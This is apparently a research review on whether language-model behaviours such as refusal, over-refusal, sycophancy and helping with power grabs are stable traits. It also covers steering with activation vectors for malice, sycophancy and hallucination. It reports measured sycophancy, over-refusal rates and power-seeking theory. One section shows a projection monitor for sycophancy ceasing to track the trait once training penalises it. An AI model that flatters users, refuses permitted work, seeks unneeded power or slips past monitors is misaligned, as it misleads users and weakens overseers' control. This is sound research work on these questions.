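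Large differences between situations are compatible with a trait. Models refused 13.8% of power-grab requests against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society, but if this increase were similar for every model, their ranking by refusal rate would stay the same. Language is more of a problem because its effect differs between models. Martorell and colleagues sent the requests in eight languages and found that each model tends to refuse more in the same languages across request types, but that the ranking of languages by refusal rate barely agrees between models. A model that refuses less than another in English could therefore refuse more in Hindi.

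### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

An assistant could reasonably answer most of the control and power requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on both safe and harmful requests and found almost no correlation (−.03) between the rate of refusing safe requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones. The rate of refusing safe requests varied widely, from 0.26% to 40.70%. A general refusal axis should produce a negative correlation, because models that refuse more safe requests should also refuse more harmful ones.

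By contrast, according to Martorell and colleagues, two earlier benchmark papers on over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. The 21-model result does not rule out a moderate relationship, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.46 to .41. Several models also complied with almost no harmful requests, which left little variation for over-refusal to predict.

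Even a zero correlation across models between refusing safe requests and complying with harmful ones wouldn't rule out a refusal trait. Whether a model refuses depends on how risky a request seems to it and how much risk it accepts. Suppose a model refuses 16% of safe requests and complies with 16% of harmful ones. If it becomes more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart, it might refuse 31% of safe requests and comply with 7% of harmful ones. If it instead gets better at telling them apart, both rates might fall to 7%. When models differ in both caution and judgment, the negative correlation produced by caution can therefore cancel the positive one produced by judgment.

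Over-refusal or harmful compliance alone is a poor measure of a refusal trait. A model can score low on over-refusal because it accepts risk or because it recognizes safe requests. To separate caution from judgment, researchers need both rates for each model, ideally on requests that are nearly identical except in how harmful they are.

### Yielding to users and yielding to sources

Sycophancy usually means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. A model might also defer to any claim that sounds authoritative, whoever makes it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared the two by attributing the same wrong trivia answers either to a "verified source" or to a user who claims to be a domain expert and is "pretty sure".

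A cited source usually persuaded the models more than the user did. In seven of eight models, a note citing a source changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without the note. OLMo-2 responded about equally to the source and the user, and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't give more wrong answers with either. Among the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion from a source had the least effect and a verified source had the most.

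These results don't yet show that deference to sources and agreement with users are separate traits. Even if every model trusted sources more than users, the models could still rank in the same order on both. The responses of OLMo-2 and Gemini show that the difference varies between models, but eight models are too few to establish how the two rankings relate. The wording is also uneven, since "verified" expresses more certainty than "pretty sure". Kumar and Chopra's interventions on internal activations are stronger evidence for a distinction, because they can reduce one kind of yielding much more than the other.

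It's also unclear whether following a verified source is a fault. A person who trusts a reference work over their own memory will sometimes copy its errors, and the models had no way to check the claim. A high score may reflect a reasonable assumption about what "verified" means, whereas abandoning a correct answer because a user insists is harder to defend.

### Yielding with and without the right answer

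In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged each answer in four ways without suggesting an alternative. They call a change from a correct answer "true sycophancy" and a change from a wrong one "uninformed deference".

All three models were more likely to change wrong answers than correct ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 49% of its correct answers and 79% of its wrong ones. The figures were 36% and 74% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 21% and 64% for GPT-5.4 mini. Llama changed the most and GPT the least for both correct and wrong answers, but the models differed more on correct answers. On the second question set, a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test, Llama again changed the largest share of both, while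 Qwen and GPT changed almost the same share of their wrong answers (68% and 69%).

The total rate of changed answers depends on both how readily a model yields to pressure and how often its first answer was wrong. A weak model will look more sycophantic than a strong one even if both respond to pressure in the same way. When the first answer was wrong, a user who says so is right, and changing it is reasonable even if the new answer is also wrong.

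The ranking of models is also unstable when only correct answers are counted. The table shows the percentage of correct TruthfulQA answers that each model changed under different kinds of pressure.

| | User says the answer is wrong | User says most people disagree | User doubts the answer | User makes an emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 41 | 39 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31 | 47 | 25 | 41 |
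| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | 17 | 13 | 16 |

Of GPT, Qwen and Llama, GPT yields least under most kinds of pressure, but on both question sets it yields more than Qwen when the user flatly says GPT is wrong. Qwen yields more than Llama only on TruthfulQA, when the user appeals to what most people think.

Language also changes which model yields more. In English, Qwen gave up 64% of its correct TruthfulQA answers and GPT gave up 26%. In Japanese, Qwen gave up 10% and GPT 23%. Differences in knowledge can't explain Qwen's pattern, because it was most accurate in English and least accurate in Japanese. Three models are too few to show how common these reversals are, but the reversals do show that a sycophancy score from English prompts with one kind of pressure may not describe a model's general tendency to yield.

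### Friendly manner and changed judgment

Other measures of sycophancy assess how a model talks to the user instead of whether it changes its answer. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) argues that these measures confuse yielding with conversational receptiveness, which is showing that one has considered another person's view while still disagreeing. For example, someone can say "I understand why you were upset, but you were wrong" without yielding at all.

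Isley and colleagues scored replies to posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used four existing indicators of social sycophancy: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing, and positivity. Among replies that told the user they were wrong, the total score correlated at .64 with a separate score for receptiveness.

That correlation is across replies, so it doesn't show whether models that are more receptive also give in more. It also arises partly because the definitions of receptiveness and social sycophancy both include validation and positivity. To test the direction of the effect, the team had a language model rewrite human comments to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored considerably higher on social sycophancy. They might have softened the criticism without reversing it,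 but the result shows that a model can look more sycophantic without changing its conclusion.

Participants in a separate 200-person experiment preferred the more receptive replies, even when they thought the person asking was in the wrong. The preference was much stronger for rewrites of human comments (1.50 points on a seven-point scale) than for rewrites of model replies (0.13 points).

The researchers could also change a model's manner and judgment separately. Telling models only to be more receptive could make them defer more. But when the models first settled on their own judgment and then wrote a receptive reply, they became more receptive without becoming more deferential. A warm manner and a willingness to yield may still go together across models, but testing this requires a separate score for each.

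### Tag questions on 106 models

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested far more models to see whether they agree more when a user asks for confirmation. In one item, a user choosing a cat's name asks either "Is Willow the better choice?" or "Willow is the better choice, right?" The model can answer only yes or no. The 20 items are choices between defensible options, and each option takes a turn as the user's favorite to cancel out the model's own preference.

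The tag effect is the percentage of yes answers with "right?" minus the percentage with the neutral question. Parikh measured it with three wordings.

| Wording of the neutral question | Yes to neutral question | Yes with "right?" | Tag effect | Models significantly below / above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the better choice? | 48% | 41% | −7.1 | 35 / 8 |
| The same question, with both options named | 31% | 29% | −1.4 | 14 / 12 |
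| Should I go with this? | 71% | 54% | −17.0 | 81 / 0 |

On average, models agree less when the user asks for confirmation, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a tag effect of −19 with the first wording and −51 with the third. With the second wording, it almost never answers yes even to the neutral question, so adding the tag can barely reduce its agreement.

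The order of the models is more stable than the size of the effect. Tag effects with the first wording correlated at .79 with those from the second and .56 with those from the third, so about 79% and 69% of pairs of models, respectively, would keep their order. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" gives nearly the same order (correlation of .89).

A closely related measure ranks the models quite differently. When the user instead writes "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", agreement rises by 24 points on average, and it rises in 105 of the 106 models. The size of this increase correlates only .29 with the tag effect, so about 59% of pairs of models rank in the same order on both measures, compared with 50% by chance. Even this correlation is probably inflated, because both effects are measured against the same neutral question, and an unusually high rate of yes answers to it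 lowers both.

Models tended to agree more when the user sounded less certain. With the first wording, ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement in 103 of 106 models, by 27.3 points on average. Some of this increase may come from models taking "maybe?" literally, since a model can accept that either name might be better. But the gap was still 20.6 points with the third wording, where that reading is less natural.

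These results suggest that models respond consistently to particular phrasings, and that these responses don't reflect a single tendency to please the user. GPT-5.6 Luna agrees 28 points less often when the user adds "right?" and 48 points more often when the user has already decided. Whether the model counts as sycophantic depends on which of these phrasings a researcher tests.

### Helping users gain power and seeking it oneself

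PowerBench measures a model's willingness to help someone gain power, which is different from a tendency to seek power for itself. A model may help with every power grab simply because it is helpful, or refuse many because it is cautious about controversial requests in general.

The refusal rates support this reading. Refusal of power grabs loads .86 on the common factor, so it shares about 74% of its variance with refusal in general. Finding out whether a model objects to power grabs in particular therefore requires comparing how often it refuses them with how often it refuses other requests. For example, Inkling and Seed 2.1 Turbo both refused 24.5% of power grabs, but Inkling also refused 21.9% of control requests while Seed refused only 9.9%, so Seed's refusals were more specific to power.

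Some evidence suggests that models respond to power itself. All 24 models refused power grabs more often than requests that only reduced someone else's power. In 20 of them, the refusal rate for power grabs was also higher than the combined rates for requests to gain power at nobody's expense and requests that only reduced someone else's power. Martorell and colleagues suggest that models may oppose the entrenchment of power, though differences between the scenarios used for the three request types could also contribute.

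Models are also more reluctant to help other AI systems gain power. When the user said it was an AI agent, refusal of power grabs rose from 21.8% to 29.7%, while refusal of control requests rose less, from 20.3% to 23.3%. This test doesn't show whether the models would seek power for themselves, because they were responding to another agent's request and had nothing to gain from their answers.

To measure a model's own pursuit of power, researchers need to give it opportunities to acquire money, permissions or influence. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark scores how much agents seek power and cause harm in text-based games. Theoretical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, seeking power is the best strategy for most goals. An agent with a high power-seeking score may therefore be good at planning for whatever goal it has, with no separate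 preference for power.

A better test of propensity would offer power that the model doesn't need for its task. For example, an agent asked to tidy one folder could find a way to access the whole system. The test would have to vary how useful the extra access is and whether the user allows it, because taking useful, permitted access may just be competent work. It would also need to offer several kinds of power, because if models that take unnecessary permissions don't also tend to take unnecessary money or influence, "power-seeking" would describe separate habits rather than one trait.

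Two of the patterns in Liu and colleagues' situations, pursuing wealth and status and claiming special treatment, are close to power-seeking. But in these situations, models choose between options in imagined human lives. Preferring an expensive car in a story is weak evidence about what a model does with real access to a computer.

### What a stable rank order can show

A stable ranking of models by how often they refuse is useful for prediction, even if its cause is unknown. If one model refuses more than another across three kinds of borderline request, it will probably refuse more on a fourth. But we can't tell from the ranking whether anything inside the models connects these refusals. A cautious developer may train its models separately to refuse dark fiction, political requests and power grabs, and they would then rank high on all three even if they had learned a separate rule for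 each.

Some of the correlation between wordings may also come from comparing old models with new ones. In five of the six main model families that Parikh compared, older releases agreed as much or more when the user added "right?", and newer ones agreed less. Release order can't explain all of the correlation, because it didn't predict the tag effect in the third wording, which still correlated at .56 with the effect in the first.

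A rank correlation also can't establish the zero point of an axis. The same models rank in a similar order under two different wordings, but they look mostly resistant to tag questions with one and evenly divided with the other. A researcher can say that one model is more sycophantic than another on this test, but needs a justified neutral condition to call either sycophantic.

Two measures may disagree because of noise, and repeating each test would show how much of the disagreement noise explains. The low correlation between tag questions and stated decisions is hard to attribute to noise alone, since tag effects agree well across different wordings, but this also depends on how reliable the stated decisions are.

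The most direct way to test for a common cause is to change one behavior in a single model and measure the others. If making a model refuse fewer safe questions about chemistry also made it refuse fewer requests for dark fiction, and a comparison intervention did not, the two kinds of refusal would have something in common inside that model. Even when two behaviors correlate across a hundred models, changing one within a model can leave the other unchanged.

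## Activation directions for malice, sycophancy and hallucination

Steering with a trait vector lets researchers change one tendency in a single model and see what else changes with it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues described a procedure for computing such vectors in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025), with malice (which they call "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination as their main examples. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues re-implemented it for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Steering at the Source* (2026). They used the same three traits plus humor, passion and a defeatist manner they call "loser".

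### Computing a trait vector

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write a short description of the trait.
2. Write five pairs of system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks for its opposite.
3. Write 20 questions whose answers could reveal the trait.
4. Have the model answer every question under every prompt, which gives 200 responses.
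5. Have another language model judge the responses, and discard those that don't follow the prompt.
6. At one layer, average the activations over all the tokens of each response, then over all the responses in each group.
7. Subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

Lu and colleagues included the judging step when they computed vectors for roles. Without it, the "evil" average would include the ordinary polite answers a model gives when it declines to play an evil assistant.

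If $T$ is the set of responses showing the trait, $N$ the set showing its opposite, and $h(x)$ the average activation over response $x$, the trait vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

To score a new response, researchers scale the vector to length 1 and project the response's activation $h$ onto it. To steer, they add a multiple $\alpha$ of the vector to the activations while the model writes:

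$$z = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert} \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose activations had only three entries, with an average of (2, 1, 0) for malicious responses and (0, 1, 0) for kind ones. Subtracting the kind average from the malicious one gives (2, 0, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0, 0). A new response with activations (1.5, 3, 1) scores 1.5 along this direction, which is closer to the malicious average of 2 than to the kind average of 0. Its second and third entries are unusual, but they don't affect the score.

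The subtraction picks up every consistent difference between the two groups, including accidental ones. Suppose the third entry tracks exclamation marks and the malicious responses contain more of them, so that their average is (2, 1, 2). The direction becomes (0.71, 0, 0.71). A kind response full of exclamation marks, at (0, 1, 2), then gets the same score, 1.41, as a malicious response without any, at (2, 1, 0).

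### How the definitions shape the vectors

The wording of a trait's description affects the vector because the prompts come from that description. In the definitions Izawa and colleagues used, an evil model is "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans" and enjoys their pain. A sycophantic model "prioritizes user satisfaction by emphasizing praise and agreement", even if this makes its answers less accurate. A hallucinating model makes things up when it is unsure, to seem better informed than it is.

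The definition of evil concerns motive, so it excludes careless advice and willingness to help a malicious user. In the opposite prompts, the model is told to show compassion and concern for human wellbeing. The vector therefore runs from compassion to cruelty, and an ordinary answer about spreadsheets may lie anywhere between them.

The definition of sycophancy combines behaviors that tests have separated. One of the five prompts instructs the model to flatter the user, another instructs it to adapt its opinions to the user's, and the vector averages over both. Isley and colleagues made a model warmer without making it more deferential, and in Parikh's tests two ways of inviting agreement ranked models quite differently. A high score on the sycophancy vector could therefore come from flattery or from deference.

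The definition of hallucination describes bluffing. The prompts tell the model to invent an answer when it doesn't know one, and the opposite prompts tell it to admit uncertainty. A model that confidently recalls a wrong date isn't bluffing, so the vector may not detect the error. Its projection is better understood as measuring willingness to fabricate than how often the model is wrong.

Every trait prompt also begins by telling the model that it is an evil, sycophancy or hallucination assistant, while every opposite prompt begins by telling it that it is a helpful assistant. Each vector may therefore include some of the general difference between playing a strange character and behaving normally, which could make the vectors for malice and hallucination look related even if the two traits have little to do with each other.

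### Steering and its side effects

Izawa and colleagues steered both models toward and away from each trait, then had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Three people compared pairs of answers and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's scores over 90% of the time. But the comparisons were easy, because one answer in each pair scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30.

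Steering toward a trait strengthens it at first, but the text soon becomes incoherent. The table gives scores for example answers by Qwen2.5-7B to a question about recycling. The model already had instructions to be humorous, and the researchers added increasing multiples of the humor vector.

| Multiple added | Humor | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
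| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

With the largest multiple, the answer consists mostly of the word "like". Steering away from a trait also damages the text, but more gradually.

A steering study that checks only standard benchmarks can miss this damage. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that turned the models' ordinary answers into nonsense. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question needs only a one-letter answer, so errors can't accumulate as they can in a long answer.

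On the coherence scale, only answers without hallucinations can get the top score, even though the judge is also instructed to ignore whether an answer is correct. Steering toward hallucination could therefore lower the coherence score even if the text remained perfectly readable.

Steering may cause the damage partly because it moves the activations so far. In the toy example, adding three times the vector to a kind response at (0, 1, 0) moves it to (6, 1, 0), far beyond the malicious average. Real interventions can be this large. When Liu and colleagues chose steering strengths for seven models, the strongest push in each was between about 2.1 and 4.1 times the average difference between the two behaviors. They considered only strengths that left the text readable, so a large push doesn't always ruin it.

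Izawa and colleagues blame the usual practice of adding the vector to the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this running total, so it carries information about facts, grammar and much else besides the trait. They looked for a narrower target among the attention heads, which move information between tokens. In each model, the same three heads in one layer contributed heavily to the vectors for all six traits. Disabling high-contribution heads in Qwen sharply reduced a trait induced by a prompt, but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

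Steering only those three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. For humor in Qwen, the average trait score the team could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above was 60.7, compared with 17.8 for ordinary residual-stream steering. The three exceptions in Llama were strengthening malice, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, adding the vector to the residual stream just after the attention step reached 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the three heads.

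The same heads serve six very different traits, which suggests that they help the model adopt a manner in general and aren't specific to malice. The exceptions in Llama also suggest that harmful behavior involves more than manner. In two larger models, similar heads appeared in several layers, so the pattern of three heads in one layer may not extend far beyond small models.

### Vectors from reasons and vectors from answers

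A vector computed from responses may mix a behavior with the way the responses are written. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 20 patterns from their behavioral profiles. Each situation had two options, and each option had a rationale explaining its appeal and an answer choosing it. They computed one vector from the activations on the rationales and another from the activations on the answers.

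The two vectors for the same pattern had an average cosine similarity of only .37. Cosine similarity uses the same formula as Tucker's congruence coefficient and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Random directions had similarities of at most .027 in absolute value with the trait vectors, so .37 is far above chance, but two versions of one trait vector should agree much more closely.

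The difference appears in the reasons a steered model gives. In one situation, six bags of groceries sit on the kitchen counter and floor. Unsteered, Llama-3.1-8B chooses the organized option. With the rationale vector, it leaves the groceries in their bags because this feels "more spontaneous and flexible". With the answer vector, it also leaves them there, but because it is "not really in the mood to unpack everything right now". Counting choices alone would not distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues call the second case trait drift, meaning that the model makes the intended choice for a reason that belongs to a different trait.

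For insincerity, the rationale vector made the model flatter a professor to get a letter, while the answer vector made it say it would give honest feedback and then call the professor a genius. For giving up easily, both vectors made the model stop before finishing some shelves. With the rationale vector, it described the remaining work as tedious, while with the answer vector, it said that family and friends could live with the imperfections.

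This comparison favors the rationale vectors, because the researchers built them from text that states the intended reason and then checked whether the steered model stated that reason. Making a model describe a motive may be easier than giving it one. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the vectors for malice, sycophancy and hallucination, which also come from averages over whole answers. Steering a model toward sycophancy might make it agree with users by strengthening a motive to please them or by weakening a motive to answer correctly.

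Steering with the rationale vectors strongly affects the models' choices. Averaged over seven models and all 20 patterns, the models chose the targeted option 21.3% of the time without steering, 82.7% when steered toward it and 9.6% when steered away from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors of the same size moved choices by only 9.1 percentage points on average, with a median of zero, so the size of the vectors alone doesn't explain the effect.

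But much of a vector's effect on choices isn't specific to its pattern. When Liu and colleagues used one pattern's vector on situations written for another, choices moved by an average of 42.8 points even when the two patterns' vectors were almost at right angles. The matching vector moved them by 77.9 points. This may be partly because different motives can lead to the same choice. In one situation, the organization and sensation-seeking vectors both made the model leave its recipes scattered, the first on the grounds that more structure was unnecessary and the second on the grounds that searching for them would be exciting.

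### Monitoring and training against the monitor

A projection can also be used to monitor sycophancy, by scoring each response without anyone reading the text. The signal is small compared with everything else in the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a cosine similarity of about .99 between the activations of two different sycophantic personas in the same situation. They therefore subtracted the activation of a neutral persona in that situation before comparing them. Raw projections from conversations about different subjects are hard to compare, because the subject may affect the projection more than the trait does.

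A monitor is less useful if it disagrees with other evidence about the trait, which can happen after training. In one small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions in which the user states a wrong answer. The training rewarded correct answers and penalized responses that a judge model rated as deferential. After training, the judge rated the responses as less deferential, but they projected slightly further toward the sycophantic end of the vector. This happened in both training runs. The increase was only about a tenth of the usual spread between responses, so it is weak evidence of a serious problem. Still, the disagreement arose even though the vector had passed the usual test of validity, in which adding it to the untrained model raised judged sycophancy from 4 to 90 out of 100.

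The model probably had not learned to hide its sycophancy from the judge, because the original, untrained model produced almost the same projections when it read the new responses. The judge and the vector therefore gave different results for the same text, possibly because they measured different things. The judge looked only at whether the reasoning accepted the user's claim, while the vector also covers praise and a general wish to please.

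The researcher then added the projection to the penalty. This time the projection fell by more than a standard deviation, but the judge's scores for deference did not change significantly. The penalty on the projection was probably too strong relative to the other penalty, and a better balance might have lowered both measures. Even so, the result shows that a projection can track a trait in ordinary responses and stop tracking it once training rewards a low projection.

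### Whether sycophancy is one direction

A single vector represents sycophancy only as a matter of degree. Jain and colleagues propose instead that a model can agree with users in three modes: to keep the relationship warm, to win approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict. They wrote a persona for each mode and tested all three, along with a neutral persona, in 948 situations involving social pressure.

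The modes are hard to tell apart in the text. A language model that read the responses identified the right condition 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing among five labels, but it recognized the conflict-avoiding mode only 18.7% of the time. Simple classifiers applied to the activations of the model that wrote the responses separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward.

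Each mode had its own system prompt, and the activations contain information about the prompt, so the classifiers may have achieved a perfect score only by learning which instructions the model received. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations that would naturally create each kind of pressure. Accuracy was still 96.7%. As they acknowledge, differences in wording could explain this result too, because situations that invite flattery use different words from situations that threaten conflict.

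Classifiers trained on one setup and tested on the other provide more convincing evidence, because they can't succeed by memorizing one set of prompts. After the researchers corrected for a constant offset between the setups, accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22, compared with about 33% for guessing. The model seems to represent something about the kind of pressure or motive that is common to both setups.

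However, the three modes differ from the neutral persona mostly along directions they share, and from each other in smaller components. This would explain why a single sycophancy vector works as well as it does. But some of the overlap comes from how Jain and colleagues defined the modes. Each is a combination of human traits, and all three include flexibility, a willingness to accommodate others.

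Adding eight directions for a mode to a neutral run recovered 98% of the behavioral change for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for avoiding conflict. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed very little. The directions are therefore enough to produce at least two of the modes, but the model can reach similar behavior without them through other parts of its activations.

In 84.7% of comparisons at layer 18, the neutral persona's activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoiding persona. Jain and colleagues suggest that training may have made conflict avoidance the model's default. A simpler reading is that the conflict-avoiding persona has the mildest effect, because its typically hedged, cautious output is already close to how an assistant writes. The researchers had predicted that it would be nearest to the baseline.

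In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) measured how much of ordinary sycophancy one vector can explain. They gave Qwen2.5-7B either sycophantic or honest instructions and measured how strongly it preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a stored normal one. They then replaced parts of the activations from the run with sycophantic instructions with values from the honest run.

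As an example in three dimensions, suppose the sycophancy vector is (1, 0, 0), and the activation is (2, 3, 1) under sycophantic instructions and (0, 1, 1) under honest ones. Replacing only the sycophantic activation's position along the vector with the honest one gives (0, 3, 1), while replacing everything else instead gives (2, 1, 1). If only the position along the vector mattered, replacing it would remove the whole effect of the sycophantic instructions.

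In the real model, replacing the activation's position along the vector removed 30% of the effect, replacing the rest of the activation removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%. The remaining 19% may reach the answer through the activations on the prompt, which the researchers did not replace. For one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, 30% is a lot, but a monitor that reads only this direction would miss much of what the instructions changed.

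The choice of tokens used to compute a vector also matters. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu computed one sycophancy vector from the end of the prompt and another from the response. Steering with the prompt vector closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and honest behavior, steering with the response vector closed 21.0%, and using both closed 74.9%. The combined effect is nearly the sum of the separate effects, so the vectors don't simply duplicate each other. Because they act at different layers and on different tokens, it is hard to say whether they represent different parts of the trait or the same part at different stages.

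The researchers also traced which connections between the model's components carry each effect. About 3,000 connections were enough to reproduce almost all of the response vector's steering effect, but about 100,000 were needed to reproduce most of the effect of the instructions themselves. A vector can therefore control sycophancy well through a small part of the model, even though the model's own sycophancy depends on a much larger part.

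### Whether refusal is one direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) gave the single-direction view early support when they reported that one direction controls whether a model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of cases, with 11 sets of requests that include harmful ones, incomplete ones, ones beyond the model's abilities, and ones that treat it as a person. The directions for these sets typically had cosine similarities between .4 and .6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Refusals on grounds of safety or policy resembled one another more than they resembled replies to incomplete or impossible requests.

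Yet steering toward any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse, as it might cite a policy, ask for missing information or gently change the subject. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to one style or subject.

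This fits the behavioral evidence well. Martorell and colleagues found that one factor described refusal rates for four kinds of request across 24 models, and the shared effect of steering could be the same general caution within a single model. This caution doesn't seem to involve better judgment about which requests are harmful, since responses to harmless requests also got worse.

The number of directions is a poor measure of the number of traits, because different directions can have similar effects. Scores on two directions can also rise and fall together even when the directions have a low cosine similarity. Suppose three responses score 1, 2 and 3 on one direction and also 1, 2 and 3 on another at right angles to it. The directions have a cosine similarity of 0, but the scores correlate perfectly. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports several refusal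 directions, and it finds that interventions on directions at right angles don't necessarily have independent effects.

Refusal also looks simpler than sycophancy in the work of Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu. After they disrupted a set of connections that supports the refusal direction, restoring only the position along that direction recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. The 30% for sycophancy came from a different kind of test, so comparing the two figures can't establish that refusal is one-dimensional and sycophancy isn't. The researchers had chosen the refusal connections because those connections support that direction, so restoring it was likely to undo most of the damage. The sycophancy test involved changing the instructions, which can affect the whole activation. The researchers don't claim that all natural refusal has one dimension.

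### Naming the trait first

Each of these vectors starts from a label that a researcher chose. If a model can follow two contrasting instructions, its average activations will differ between them, and subtracting one average from the other will give a vector. Izawa and colleagues got a working vector for "loser" from prompts they wrote with GPT-5. It steered the model toward resigned, defeatist answers, much as the other vectors steered it toward malice or flattery. Few people would consider being a loser one of the basic dimensions on which language models differ, so a working vector is not enough to show that a trait is such a dimension.

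A successful steering test shows that the model can represent a behavior and that the vector helps produce it. A vector for talking like a pirate would probably pass the same test. The test doesn't show that models vary in the behavior when nobody asks for it, or that the trait is distinct from similar ones. The evidence for three modes of sycophancy has the same weakness. Jain and colleagues named the modes in advance and note that others may exist, and a fourth persona with its own instructions might have formed an equally clear cluster.

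The method can still provide evidence against a proposed axis if the vector fails to change behavior or explains little of the behavior that occurs without steering. The response vector, for example, left more than two thirds of the sycophancy effect unexplained. The method can also confirm that an axis exists inside one model, but it can't discover an axis that nobody has thought to name. To do that, researchers need to start with a large collection of vectors and look for the main ways they differ, as Lu and colleagues did with principal components.

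## Maps of many personas and traits inside a model

A principal component analysis of hundreds of role vectors finds the main axes one at a time. If $r_i$ is the vector for role $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all roles, the first component is the direction of length 1 along which the roles differ most:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(u \cdot (r_i - \bar{r})\big)^2$$

Each later component solves the same problem among directions at right angles to the earlier ones.

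Suppose activations have two entries, and the role vectors are (−3, 1) for a bard, (−3, −1) for a ghost, (3, 1) for an analyst and (3, −1) for a reviewer. The average is (0, 0), and the first entry accounts for 36 of the 40 units of squared distance from it. The first component is therefore (1, 0), which accounts for 90% of the variance. The researcher names the component only after calculating it, by looking at which roles lie at each end and choosing a name such as "fantastical to professional".

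The components still depend on the list of roles, because they describe how that particular collection varies. If the list held only the bard and the ghost, the first component would be (0, 1), and the analysis would not show the difference between fantastical and professional characters.

### Roles and traits in three models

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to develop a list of 275 roles, ranging from occupations such as engineer and consultant to a trickster, a ghost and a hive. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model classified whether each answer fully played the role or still came from an AI with some of the role's features. Each role could yield one vector for each kind of answer, so the analysis used between 377 and 463 vectors per model. The team repeated the analysis with 240 traits, such as calm, curious and flippant.

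| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 70% of variance, roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components needed for 70% of variance, traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Ends of role component 1 | trickster, bard / engineer, analyst | trickster, wanderer / evaluator, reviewer | ghost, bard / evaluator, reviewer |
| Ends of role component 2 | chef, bartender / synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive / teenager, amateur | swarm, hive / teenager, amateur |
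| Ends of role component 3 | archaeologist, collector / teacher, tutor | caregiver, counselor / hacker, spy | idealist, survivor / robot, mathematician |

The first role component is nearly the same in all three models. The team measured how closely each role aligned with the component in each model, and these values correlated above .92 across roles for every pair of models. The models' ordinary answers, given without playing a character, lie at the professional end of the component, about 3% of the range from the edge. They are not extreme on any of the next nine components, where they lie at least 27% of the range from either edge.

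Agreement drops quickly after the first component. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlate at .89, but neither correlates above .61 with Gemma. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at .56, and both are almost unrelated to Gemma. The trait maps are more similar across models, with correlations of at least .70 on each of the first three components. In all three models, the first trait component runs from calm or diplomatic traits to flippant or volatile ones.

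In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of one of the three main models, even the first role component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the assistant axis directly, by subtracting the average activation for all fully played roles from the average activation for the model's default answers. At the middle layer of the three main models, this direction has a cosine similarity above .71 with the first component. This method is more dependable, but it loses some of the map's advantage because the researcher again decides what to contrast.

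Together, these components account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat answers. The rest probably reflects subject matter and grammar.

### The axis before assistant training

The team found nearly identical components in the untrained and trained versions of Gemma, with cosine similarities of .93, .87 and .83. The two versions' vectors for individual roles had similarities above .99.

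This evidence is weaker than the numbers make it seem, because both versions of Gemma read the same answers, written by the trained model. A ghost's monologue differs from an analyst's report in vocabulary and sentence structure, and any competent language model will represent those differences. The comparison shows that assistant training hardly changed how Gemma represents the characters, but it doesn't show that the untrained version would portray them the same way.

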